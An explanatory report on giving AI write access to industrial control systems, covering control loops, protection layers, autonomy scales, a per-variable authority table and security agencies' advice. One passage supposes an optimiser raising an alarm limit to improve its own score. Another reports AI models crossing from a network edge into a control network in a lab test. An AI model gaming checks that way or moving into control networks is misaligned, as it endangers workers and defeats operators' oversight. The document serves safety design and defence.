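# Letting AI write commands to industrial control systems: autonomy levels, safety envelopes and human override

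## How a plant is controlled and where an AI could write to it

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and networks that keeps a physical process running, for example by controlling the temperature in a reactor, the level in a tank or the speed of a conveyor. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and factories all use these systems. They are a type of operational technology (OT), the general name for computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

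Industrial plants first used AI to read data. Software predicted when a pump would fail or flagged a batch that looked wrong, and a person decided what to do. Vendors and researchers are now building AI systems that also send commands to change values in the control system. Such a command is called a write-back. A wrong write-back can move a valve before anyone notices the mistake. The harm depends largely on what the command changes and which other parts of the plant can still correct it, so it helps to understand first how a plant works without AI.

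### One control loop

The smallest unit of control is the loop. A 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes its parts as a sensor, a controller and an actuator such as a valve. Suppose a chemical reaction heats a tank, and cold water running through a jacket around the tank cools it. The sensor sends the controller a measured value, say 152 °C. The controller compares this with its setpoint, or target value, say 150 °C. Because the tank is 2 degrees too hot, the controller calculates an output, the signal that opens the water valve from 40 to 43 percent. More water flows, the tank cools a little, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes, depending on the process.

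Controllers usually calculate the output with PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional part adjusts the output in proportion to the error, which is the gap between the measurement and the setpoint. The integral part adds up the error over time, so a small, persistent error keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps the swings. An instrument manual, ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*, labels the three tuning values gain, reset and rate. Tuning can't overcome saturation, which occurs when the water valve is fully open and a larger output brings no more cooling.

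Control loops can also be stacked, so that one controller gives another its setpoint. Plants worked this way long before anyone proposed letting an AI give setpoints. *Industrial Process Control Systems* (Alford and Buckbee, 2020) gives the example of a heat exchanger with two controllers in cascade. The output of the temperature controller becomes the setpoint of a second controller, which moves the steam valve to regulate the flow and reacts faster to disturbances.

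### Controllers and their modes

Two kinds of computer run most of these loops. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that typically controls one machine or one part of a plant, and it can handle several hundred devices or loops. A distributed control system (DCS) joins many controllers and operator screens in one network and can cover a whole site. Alford and Buckbee explain that some DCSs control equipment directly, while others supervise PLCs that do. Both have real-time operating systems, because a mechanical control may need a new command at least every 50 milliseconds. According to NIST, both usually stay in service for 10 to 15 years. New engineers sometimes find equipment over 20 years old, so an AI system will often have to work with controllers a decade older than it is.

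The controller's mode determines what an outside program can do to a loop. In manual mode the operator sets the output directly, while in automatic mode the operator sets the setpoint and the controller calculates the output. Instrumentation Tools' *Supervisory Control* also describes an automatic mode with a remote setpoint, which a supervising computer supplies. Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* distinguishes two remote modes. In remote-cascade mode an outside application writes the setpoint and the normal algorithm still determines the output. In remote-output mode the application bypasses the algorithm and writes the output directly.

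Controllers have some built-in protection for these handovers. The Yokogawa device resets its algorithm at a mode change so that the valve does not jump. According to a contributor to the user forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a controller on Emerson's DeltaV control system can leave its remote mode automatically if the outside value has not changed within a set time. Software can also write the mode. Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* describes controllers that take their mode sometimes from a user program and sometimes from an operator.

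### The layers around the loop

A hazardous plant has further layers of protection beyond its control loops, and each layer acts when the ones before it have failed to control the process.

1. Basic control is the loops themselves, run by the DCS and PLCs.
2. Supervisory optimisation is software that looks at a whole unit and adjusts the setpoints of the basic controllers, to save energy or raise production. Model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to choose the next moves within limits, is the established form.
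3. Alarms tell an operator that a measurement has left its normal range, and the operator responds.
4. Interlocks block commands that could start a hazard. An interlock might keep a feed valve shut while the stirrer is off.
5. The safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers call that action a trip.
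6. Physical relief works without any computer. Under excess pressure a relief valve opens or a rupture disk bursts. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* places a dike to hold spills after these, and emergency response after the dike.

Supervisory optimisation exists to make money and provides no protection. Much the same is true of basic control, which companies normally design "to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents", according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

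Under *Control systems*, the regulator HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of running. The company must also treat that system's failure as a possible start of an accident, and may not count the system as protection. The failure rate assumed for an operator who has to respond to an alarm is typically one in ten, or one in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

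An AI that writes setpoints therefore joins a layer that the safety analysis already expects to fail occasionally. But HSE also wants control system failures to trigger the protective layers no more often than the designers anticipated. An AI that pushed the process to its trip point every month would not meet that condition, even if the trip worked every time.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort a plant's computers into numbered levels, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government agencies for cyber security, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) to show where AI is or could be used.

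| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads, holding a known safe state |
| 2 | DCS, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, data archives | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
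| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow and analysis |

Nearly all the AI uses in the right-hand column only read data. The exceptions are at level 1, where a small model may help balance a load or hold a safe state.

Whether a command can reach its target also depends on the level it comes from. NIST advises plants to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can communicate, so a computer at level 4 cannot reach levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. Some plants also install a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data out and nothing in. Write-back from an AI in an office network or a cloud service then requires a new inward path through defences built to prevent one. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend instead that the plant push data out to the AI and grant it no standing access.

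### What an AI could write

The mildest command an AI can write is a new setpoint, the target that the controller then works to reach. If the AI writes every five minutes and the controller recalculates every second, the controller makes 300 corrections between two writes, many of them for disturbances not yet in the AI's data. Engineers can also limit the range of setpoints that the controller will accept, but the plant may still be unable to reach a setpoint within that range. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a temperature setpoint that is numerically valid but infeasible because the cooling is already at its limit.

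An AI that writes an output takes the controller's place, so the loop no longer corrects itself between writes. If the cooling water warms up a second after a write, the valve stays where it is until the next write. If the AI crashes, the valve may stay there indefinitely unless the controller drops out of its remote mode. The alarms and everything after them still work.

An AI could also change a controller's mode or advance a sequence. A mode command can take one controller, or twenty at once, out of automatic. A sequence command moves the plant to its next stage, such as filling, heating, adding the catalyst or draining. Normally a fixed program or an operator holds the plant at each stage until conditions are right for the next, and an AI that can issue sequence commands can skip that check. Such errors are also hard to reverse. Unlike a high temperature, which a controller can bring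 back down, a reagent can't be taken back out of a tank. HSE therefore asks for safeguards outside the control system wherever a batch sequence mixes materials that could react badly in the wrong quantities.

Changing an alarm limit has no direct effect on the process, but it can delay the operator's response. If an AI raises a high-temperature limit too far, the operator gets no alarm until the process is nearly at the trip point. The AI might have a good reason to propose the change, since floods of needless alarms are a real hazard in control rooms. But NIST groups unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds with unauthorised commands, as incidents that could damage equipment or endanger life.

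The most consequential write is to the control logic, the program inside the PLC or DCS. It contains the PID calculation, the accepted range of setpoints, the alarm limits, often some of the interlocks, and the rule for switching the AI off. A mistake here can undo all of them, leaving only a separate SIS and physical relief as protection. Bad logic also keeps running until an engineer finds it, even if the AI is switched off, whereas the next write replaces a bad setpoint. One old barrier to logic changes is the mechanical key switch on many PLCs, which NIST advises plants to leave in the "Run" position except during programming.

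This order ranks the writes by what is left to correct an error. The size of the change and the equipment it affects also matter. A badly wrong setpoint on a dangerous reactor can do far more harm than a wrong output to an office fan.

### The kinds of AI

A learned process model, trained on past data, predicts what the plant will do. It might estimate the temperature twenty minutes ahead for each setpoint under consideration. A separate optimiser then picks the setpoint with the best forecast. Engineers can check the forecasts against what happened, which makes errors fairly visible. The typical problem is drift, in which the plant changes, through a new raw material or a fouled heat exchanger, but the model still predicts its earlier behaviour.

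A reinforcement learning controller computes a command directly from measurements. Developers train it by letting it try actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting it to earn a higher score. The controller can be fast and can find actions that no engineer would have programmed. But it may contain no explicit forecast to check, and any gaps in the simulator or the score carry over to it.

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) are the newest kind of AI in plant control. An LLM produces text in response to text, and an agent connects it to tools for looking things up and acting. Such an agent can read alarms, procedures and piping diagrams, which other kinds of AI cannot easily do, and researchers have tried it at several points on the list of writes. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) put LLMs in charge of a physical greenhouse testbed and compared one that worked from its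 prompt alone with others that could query a database or use a prediction model. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents respond to events in the plant with commands in a fixed format, which pass through a digital twin, a software replica updated with live data. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) uses agents to design a control strategy from written requirements and test it in simulation.

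Researchers disagree about how directly such an agent should control equipment. Vyas and colleagues consider LLMs unsuitable as direct controllers because their answers vary between runs and they may invent component names or ignore equipment limits. In their design, the LLM proposes actions, a separate check accepts or rejects them, and conventional controllers run the loops. A cloud-hosted model can handle decisions that can wait tens of seconds, but it is too slow for many loops. The greenhouse experiment does not really contradict this, since a greenhouse warms and cools slowly and can tolerate a poor command that a reactor might not.

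Regulators and security agencies are wary of all three. HSE calls a learning system that directly controls a process "novel" and requires an adequate assessment of its risks. Its guidance relies on standards from the 1980s and 1990s. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

### An invented reactor

Arguments about AI in control rooms become vague without numbers, so one example will serve throughout. It is an invented reactor, similar to the cooled tank described above, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

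| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 150 °C |
| High alarm | 160 °C |
| Automatic trip | 170 °C |
| Normal feed | 9 t/h |
| Maximum feed | 10 t/h |
| Heat to be removed, in kW | feed × (temperature − 100) |
| Most heat the cooling system can remove | 510 kW |
| What the AI may write | a new temperature setpoint, every five minutes |

In the formula, feed is in tonnes per hour and temperature in degrees Celsius. Heat rises with both, because more feed means more material reacting and a hotter tank makes the reaction faster. Real reactions tend to speed up more steeply than this linear formula predicts. They can also lose their cooling in ways that a formula doesn't include. HSE gives the example of a stirrer whose blades have come off. The shaft still turns at the right speed, so a speed sensor shows nothing wrong, but the mixture loses heat more slowly until the reaction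 runs away.

### Where the views part

Some engineers would keep AI read-only. Others would let it write commands within fixed limits, and still others would let AI agents handle upsets and run whole units. Even if they agreed on nearly everything above, they could still disagree on four questions.

- Can engineers specify the safety envelope, meaning the plant states and commands within which the AI may act, completely enough for something other than the AI to enforce it? The unreachable setpoint suggests that a simple list of minimum and maximum values may fall short.
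- Does protection stay independent once an AI is writing? The trip at 170 °C is worth most if nothing the AI does can change it, mislead it or wear it out.
- Can people take over in time? An operator who already counts as failing one time in ten may do worse after months of watching an AI do the job well.
- What does a trial prove? An AI can run for weeks on live data with nobody applying its commands, and the plant will never have reacted to a single one of them.

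## Grading how much an AI may do on its own

An AI's role in a plant can range from only reading data to running a unit by itself. In advisory mode, the AI recommends a change and an operator decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the AI's commands take effect without a person entering them. Engineers have graded these roles on numbered scales since 1978, and vendors and researchers still quote the numbers. But a "level 3" on one scale can be a "level 1" on another, and a control engineer can't use either number to configure a system.

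### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It set out ten levels of automation at a time when people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The right-hand column below applies each level to the invented reactor, where the AI has calculated that 152 °C would be a better setpoint than the current 150 °C.

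| Level | What the computer does | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator chooses a setpoint and types it in |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every setpoint from 145 to 155 °C |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | The screen lists 149, 151 and 152 °C |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows 152 °C |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the computer writes 152 °C |
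| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer writes 152 °C after two minutes unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer writes 152 °C and shows a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator has to look the change up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer reports only some of its changes |
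| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer writes 152 °C and the operator's objection has no effect |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the computer does nothing if the operator has left the desk, but from level 6 it acts unless someone objects in time. Level 5 is the first that needs a working path for write-back, but a person still makes every decision, so a plant can open that path without giving the AI any authority of its own. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. Level 10 excludes human override, a person's power to stop or replace the AI's commands whatever the AI does.

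Critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replied in his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the original report was never meant to provide any.

A single number for the whole job also doesn't show which parts of it are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and graded each one separately. At the reactor, these might be reading the thermometers, forecasting the temperature twenty minutes ahead, choosing 152 °C and writing it to the controller. An advisory AI can be almost fully automatic in the first three stages and do nothing in the fourth. The automatic trip has nearly the opposite profile. It does almost no analysis, only comparing one measurement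 with 170 °C, and then acts without waiting for human approval.

Write-back raises the grade of the acting stage and changes the operator's job. According to *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, automating action to a high degree can create a supervision task that doesn't exist at lower levels. Operators who type in every setpoint know what each one is, but once the AI writes the setpoints, someone has to watch the AI. The same paper adds that even experts have trouble telling some types and levels of automation apart. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, warn that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems actually behave. A grade records who has been given a task but is weak evidence of how well that person will do it.

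### Scales for process plants

The scale that fits a refinery or chemical works most closely comes from ABB, a maker of control systems. In *The Autonomous Industrial Plant*, Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2019) adapted the car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles to industrial plants. According to an earlier magazine article, *Autonomous systems* by Gamer and Isaksson, the levels combine the range of tasks the system handles with the role left to people. Isaksson (2019) described the levels for the control room in a talk also called *The Autonomous Industrial Plant*.

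| Level | What the system does | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatic | Control all equipment by hand |
| 1 | Runs the control loops in steady state and raises alarms | Give setpoints, and handle start-up, shutdown and changes of product or load by hand |
| 2 | Assists in every phase, including start-up, and offers decision support for faults | State what the plant should achieve, ask for help when needed, correct faults |
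| 3 | Starts up and shuts down on request, corrects known deviations, proposes solutions for other faults | Confirm the proposals and act as fallback |
| 4 | Has full control in certain situations and corrects or avoids faults there | Supervise |
| 5 | Has full control in all situations | Nothing; the operator may be absent |

Gamer and Isaksson draw the main dividing line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a person is in active control at all times, and from level 3 the person's role is passive at most. In *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, Wiese writes that the operator at level 3 must still be ready to take back control whenever the system requests it.

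Real projects don't always fit a single level. Isaksson and Gamer's *Autonomous systems – five years on* describes a "one button start-up" that ABB built for Aasta Hansteen, a Norwegian gas field 300 km from land. It saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours. In Isaksson's talk, the general definitions give start-up on request as an example of level 2, while the control-room column puts automated start-up on request at level 3. The project also relied on knowledge that ABB and its customer had built up over years of operating platforms, so AI is only one of several ways for a plant to move up the scale, and another is to automate what its people already know.

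The consultancy ARC Advisory Group also uses a scale from 0 to 5, but its levels don't match ABB's. A plant whose PID loops hold their setpoints is at level 2 for ARC and level 1 for ABB. ARC's level 4 begins with cases such as a system that detects a failing pump and switches to the standby by itself. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, which Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer wrote for the plant-user associations WIB and NAMUR, calls ARC's levels too general to implement and redefines levels 3 to 5 by process unit. In its worked example, a plant reaches level 3 by adding model predictive control, while operators still do much of the start-up and shutdown by hand. That plant comes closest to ABB's level 1. A vendor and a customer could therefore sign a contract for "level 3" with quite different plants in mind.

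### Permission apart from capability

The plant scales also mix what a system can do with what it is permitted to do. For write-back, an authority level is what the AI is permitted to do without a new human decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil on this distinction. It compares an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still needs a signature first.

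Their permission levels run from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent does one task when a person calls it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it carries out several steps under supervision. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but no longer watch each step, and at A5 they set only policy. A parallel capability scale runs from C1, a simple tool, to C5, which they liken to a plant manager. Reviewers assess capability first, which fixes the highest permission they may consider. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

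Zheng and colleagues report two systems in use, each allowed one level less autonomy than it is capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a person oversees it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Neither system writes to a control system, so these examples show that a company can apply the procedure, but not how well it works for valves and heaters.

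This scheme depends largely on whether an action can be reversed. An action at A3 needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some mechanism that limits the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to stored source code as reversible, and an agent's control commands to a chemical process as irreversible.

For the reactor, that second judgement is too coarse, because whether a write is reversible depends on the state of the plant as well as on the kind of command. Suppose the AI raises the setpoint from 150 to 152 °C at the normal feed of 9 t/h, and the operator puts it back ten minutes later. The tank returns to 150 °C, and the lasting effect is about 1.5 tonnes of slightly different product. At the maximum feed of 10 t/h, holding 152 °C would mean removing 520 kW of heat, and the cooling system can remove only 510 kW. Once the tank has passed 151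 °C, restoring the old setpoint no longer brings the temperature down, and the operator has to cut the feed.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use reversibility more strictly. They study computer service operations, where an agent might restart a program or undo a software release, and define five authority levels by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. At the highest level, a closed loop may take only reversible actions that people have approved in advance, whereas Zheng and colleagues allow irreversible actions at A4 and A5, given stronger justification and safeguards. Zhao's rule is the safer starting point for a reactor, although it gives a heavy responsibility to whoever decides which actions count as reversible. Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited could write;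 14 gave advice and six investigated without writing.

The two papers also differ on whether a tool's capability should limit its permissions. In ExxonMobil's scheme, a C1 tool can have at most A1, so it acts only when a person calls it. Yet a PID controller, which is a very simple tool, moves a valve every second without anyone's approval. Zhao and colleagues allow a narrow controller to carry out one approved recovery action even if it has no general diagnostic ability. Even in Zheng's text, a less capable system can have more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. For plant control, scope seems a better basis than capability for deciding how much a tool may do on its own.

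An earlier scale, in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, a consultant gives feedback on the agent's plans, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues too treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, but Zheng and colleagues find that the scale lacks a procedure for judging capability and consequences. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability, because it gives an agent the top level for completing its tasks without help, which is largely a measure of capability.

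The role scale is awkward for a control room in two ways. The user can be another AI, so an "approver" need not be a person. The roles also tie how often the agent consults the user to whether the user can take over. A consultant, for example, may only be able to send the agent messages, with no way to take direct control. A plant needs to keep the two separate, because an operator the AI rarely consults must still be able to put the loop in manual.

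### What a single number leaves out

The car scale works fairly well because driving is one task with few targets. Isaksson contrasts a car's speed and lane position with the dozens to hundreds of setpoints in a plant, and notes that any driver can drive any car while operators can't easily move between plants. The scale also assumes that a person takes over from the machine when something goes wrong. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, note that a remotely operated plant may need the reverse. If the communication link fails, no person is in charge, and either an autonomous system takes over or the plant shuts itself down safely.

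People who design and use these scales no longer assign a single level to a whole plant. ARC Advisory Group expects different parts of a plant to be at different levels, and Litjens and colleagues grade by process unit. Isaksson's talk has separate columns for the control room, field work and production planning. A trend report from ACHEMA, a trade fair for the process industries, advises companies to decide which functions should become autonomous, and adds that the highest level is not automatically the most economical.

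A single AI on a single reactor can need more than one grade. If its training data comes almost entirely from steady running, the plant might allow it closed-loop control in that mode but only let it advise during start-up. Giving it one grade for both modes would either overstate its authority during start-up ("level 4") or understate it during steady running ("level 1").

An autonomy level also doesn't specify which variables the AI may change, how far, how fast or for how long. Suppose two plants both let an AI write the temperature setpoint and inform the operator afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The first plant limits each write to a change of 1 °C and sets no other limit. If the AI writes every five minutes, it can move the setpoint 12 °C in an hour, and ten writes would raise it from 150 °C to the high alarm at 160 °C. The second plant allows the same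 step but no more than 3 °C in any hour. Both plants are at level 7, but only the second gives the operator much time to notice a mistake.

Levels still help people agree on who is responsible. Gamer and Isaksson wanted suppliers and customers to be able to state where they are and where they want to be, and a lawyer or plant manager can follow six levels more easily than a list of controller settings. Zheng and colleagues link each permission level to a typical failure. At A2 it is bad advice that a person followed, at A3 it is an unwanted action, and at A4 it is usually a mistake in the goals or constraints that people set beforehand. After an accident, the level therefore indicates which decisions investigators should examine first, which is a good reason to include it in a contract or risk review. The level is not enough on its own, though, because two parties can agree on it without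 ever discussing the 3 °C.

### An authority table

The remedy is to record the AI's permission separately for each variable it could write, with one table row per variable. One column gives the level of autonomy, which can be described using the older scales. In the table below, "advisory" corresponds to level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank and "closed loop" to level 7. A more cautious plant could choose level 6, which gives the operator time to veto an action before the AI carries it out. The reactor and the values in the table are invented.

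| Variable | Operating mode | Level | Limits | Conditions that must hold | Who may grant and revoke | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint | Steady running | Closed loop; advisory in all other modes | 145 to 153 °C; at most 1 °C per write and 3 °C in any hour | Feed × (new setpoint − 100) is at most 480 kW; no active alarm on the reactor | Grant: plant manager and process safety engineer together. Revoke: any operator on shift | After 30 days, or on any change to the AI, the controller or the raw material |
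| Feed rate | Steady running | Advisory; no advice in other modes | Recommendations from 8 to 9.5 t/h | New feed × (setpoint − 100) is at most 480 kW; an operator enters the value | Grant: operations manager. Revoke: any operator on shift | After 90 days, or on the same changes |
| High-temperature alarm limit | All | Never writable | Stays at 160 °C | None can permit a write | Nobody may grant it | Does not expire |

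The heat condition in the first row keeps 30 kW of cooling in reserve. It permits any setpoint up to the limit of 153 °C at the normal feed, but nothing above 148 °C at the maximum feed, where the AI could not write the normal setpoint of 150 °C. A plain upper limit of 153 °C would have allowed a setpoint that needs 530 kW of cooling. The control system has to check these conditions itself, because a faulty AI may also be wrong about whether they hold.

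Two people must agree to give the AI closed-loop control of the temperature setpoint, but any one operator can revoke it without giving a reason. Stopping the AI unnecessarily makes the plant slightly less efficient for a few hours, while failing to stop it when necessary could destroy the reactor.

The expiry column borrows from the "autonomy certificates" of Feng and colleagues, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, and a change to any of these, such as a new catalyst or a retuned controller, can invalidate it. With the 30-day limit, a permission expires even if nobody records such a change, and before people forget why they gave it.

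The feed rate stays advisory because more feed adds both heat and material, and the material can't be taken back out. The AI can still recommend 9.5 t/h when the conditions allow it, and the operator can check the tank, the cooling water and the next shift's plans before entering the number.

The alarm limit has its own row even though the AI may never write to it, because a later engineer could read a missing row as an oversight and fill it in. Raising the limit is also tempting. If developers score an optimiser partly on how few alarms it causes, this is the easiest way to improve its score.

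A table like this works only if it handles combinations of values well. Here the heat condition links temperature and feed, and one formula is enough. But a unit with 50 writable setpoints has 1,225 pairs, and engineers may not know which pairs matter until two values that are each acceptable alone prove dangerous together.

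## The case for read-only AI, with the plant deciding on every change

If engineers can't list every dangerous combination of setpoints, one option is to stop the AI from writing setpoints at all. The AI reads plant data and gives advice, but every change still comes from an operator or the plant's own controllers. Security agencies tend to favour this arrangement, and at least one large supplier of control systems builds its AI products around it. NAMUR, the plant users' association, has added a procedure that lets an outside system request a change but not make it.

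### What a plant gains by withholding write access

Suppose the AI at the hypothetical reactor can only advise, and it crashes. The controller keeps the reactor at 150 °C, and the operator stops receiving suggestions. Nobody has to design a fallback, a control arrangement that takes over from a failed AI, because the ordinary controls were running the reactor all along.

A wrong answer is also less likely to reach the process. Suppose the AI works from an old feed reading of 9 t/h after the feed has risen to 10 t/h, and so recommends 152 °C. The cooling system can't hold that temperature at the higher feed. An AI with unchecked write access would change the setpoint within five minutes. An advisory AI can only display the number, and the operator who would have to type it in may remember raising the feed an hour ago.

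Read-only AI also requires less revision of the safety analysis. An AI that writes commands is another part of the control system that can fail and start an accident. An advisory AI stays outside that system, so engineers can replace its model every month and mainly need to check whether the advice has got better or worse.

When AI is read-only, the operator who enters a setpoint is still responsible for it under existing procedures. No one has to work out whether a bad setpoint was the fault of the AI's developer, the company that connected it or the engineer who set its limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that plants put an AI's recommendations through the change management process they already use to review and approve alterations.

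The remaining advantage is security, since a path that admits an AI's commands may also admit an attacker's. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network. Real attackers have had easier targets. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that recent attacks hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and that much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet.

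A read-only AI doesn't close the existing paths into a plant's network. The security company Forescout found that only 13 percent of OT network segments are fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). For most plants, then, the security argument for read-only AI is that write-back would add another path.

Reading data can also cause problems. A program that requests too much data can slow the network the controllers use. In a fictional planning example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the plant caps the load from data collection at 80 percent of the network's bandwidth. The agencies also warn that a central store of operating data helps attackers plan a more precise attack.

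### What the security agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other agencies, from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Published on 3 December 2025, it is the most detailed official advice on the subject. It does not prohibit write-back, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

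The advice to push data out of the plant, or pass it through an intermediary, comes closest to the read-only view. Who opens the connection matters even if the AI only reads data. An AI that fetches its own data needs the plant network to accept a connection from outside, and an attacker who takes over the AI can try to use that connection for more than reading data. With a push, a computer inside the plant collects temperatures and flows and sends copies out.

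Where data has to reach a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", which are holding areas between the plant's network and the business network. The plant writes its data there, the AI reads the copies, and the company keeps a record of what passed through. One-way transfer keeps commands out of the plant, but the data can still leak once it has left, so the company has to protect the copies.

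The agencies tell plants to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. At the reactor, engineers might disconnect the AI if its temperature forecasts are off by more than 2 °C for an hour.

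The agencies' best-known sentence is the warning that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They define safety as physical safety, so the warning doesn't cover every setpoint an LLM might choose. But it does cover some changes that look like quality decisions. Raising the reactor from 150 to 152 °C is a question of product quality at a feed of 9 t/h, but at 10 t/h it is a safety decision because the cooling can't keep up.

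The agencies' document is voluntary and does not ban AI control. A threshold for returning to non-AI control would have little purpose if AI never controlled anything. The agencies even consider AI that updates control logic, the most consequential kind of write, and ask plants to add points at which a person can intervene. The two worked examples are nevertheless cautious. Both concern a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and the main risk in one is that the plant replaces a generator part too early.

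The agencies also point out that a plant may acquire AI without planning to, because some OT devices now come with it built in. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to require disclosure of AI features from suppliers and to keep the ability to switch them off. A company that has decided on read-only AI therefore has to check the equipment it buys as well as its own projects.

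Official advice in 2026 has added to this document without replacing it. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which ASD's ACSC and five other agencies wrote about AI agents in ordinary IT systems. It is stricter in tone than the earlier document, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The agencies say a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. But they also recommend gradually increasing an agent's autonomy as experience grows, and for OT they refer readers back to the December guidance.

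NIST has begun work on a more specific profile, or set of recommended practices, for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The note's examples range from diagnostic assistants to AI optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor when conditions turn bad, so NIST doesn't seem to be starting from a read-only rule. It has not yet published the profile. NIST has also released a draft revision of its general guide, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments due by 30 November, but the announcement doesn't list AI among the updates.

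### A supplier that keeps AI out of the loop

Emerson, which makes the Ovation control system for power stations and waterworks, sells read-only AI. Its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* places the AI in a layer beside the control system and outside the control loop. Conventional control logic runs the plant and behaves predictably. The AI searches manuals and past data, looks for abnormal behaviour, suggests likely causes and recommends actions to the operator.

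The reasoning is that modern power stations have become harder for people to run, while the control loops still work well. Wind and solar output varies, demand changes quickly, and operators have more information to interpret in less time. An assistant that finds the right page of a procedure in seconds helps them without operating any equipment. Emerson also recommends running the AI on site or in another secure environment, partly to keep the plant's data private.

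Emerson is now adding agents for jobs such as start-up, shutdown and alarm management. It says they support "structured, context-aware actions" under full human oversight, a description that could cover more than advice. The company still says that AI does not control the plant. This is Emerson's account of its own products and includes no results from plants that use them, but it does show that a company can sell a range of AI tools for the control room without giving any of them write access.

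### A second channel for reading

If the AI stays outside the control system, the plant still needs a way to get data out to it. Much of the useful information in a chemical works never leaves the instruments. A flow meter may record its own internal temperature or signs of wear, but the control system may have been built fifteen years ago to read only the flow. Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, describe the traditional structure as a closed pyramid, in which each layer depends closely on the next. Adding new technology inside the pyramid can require changes at every layer, by several manufacturers.

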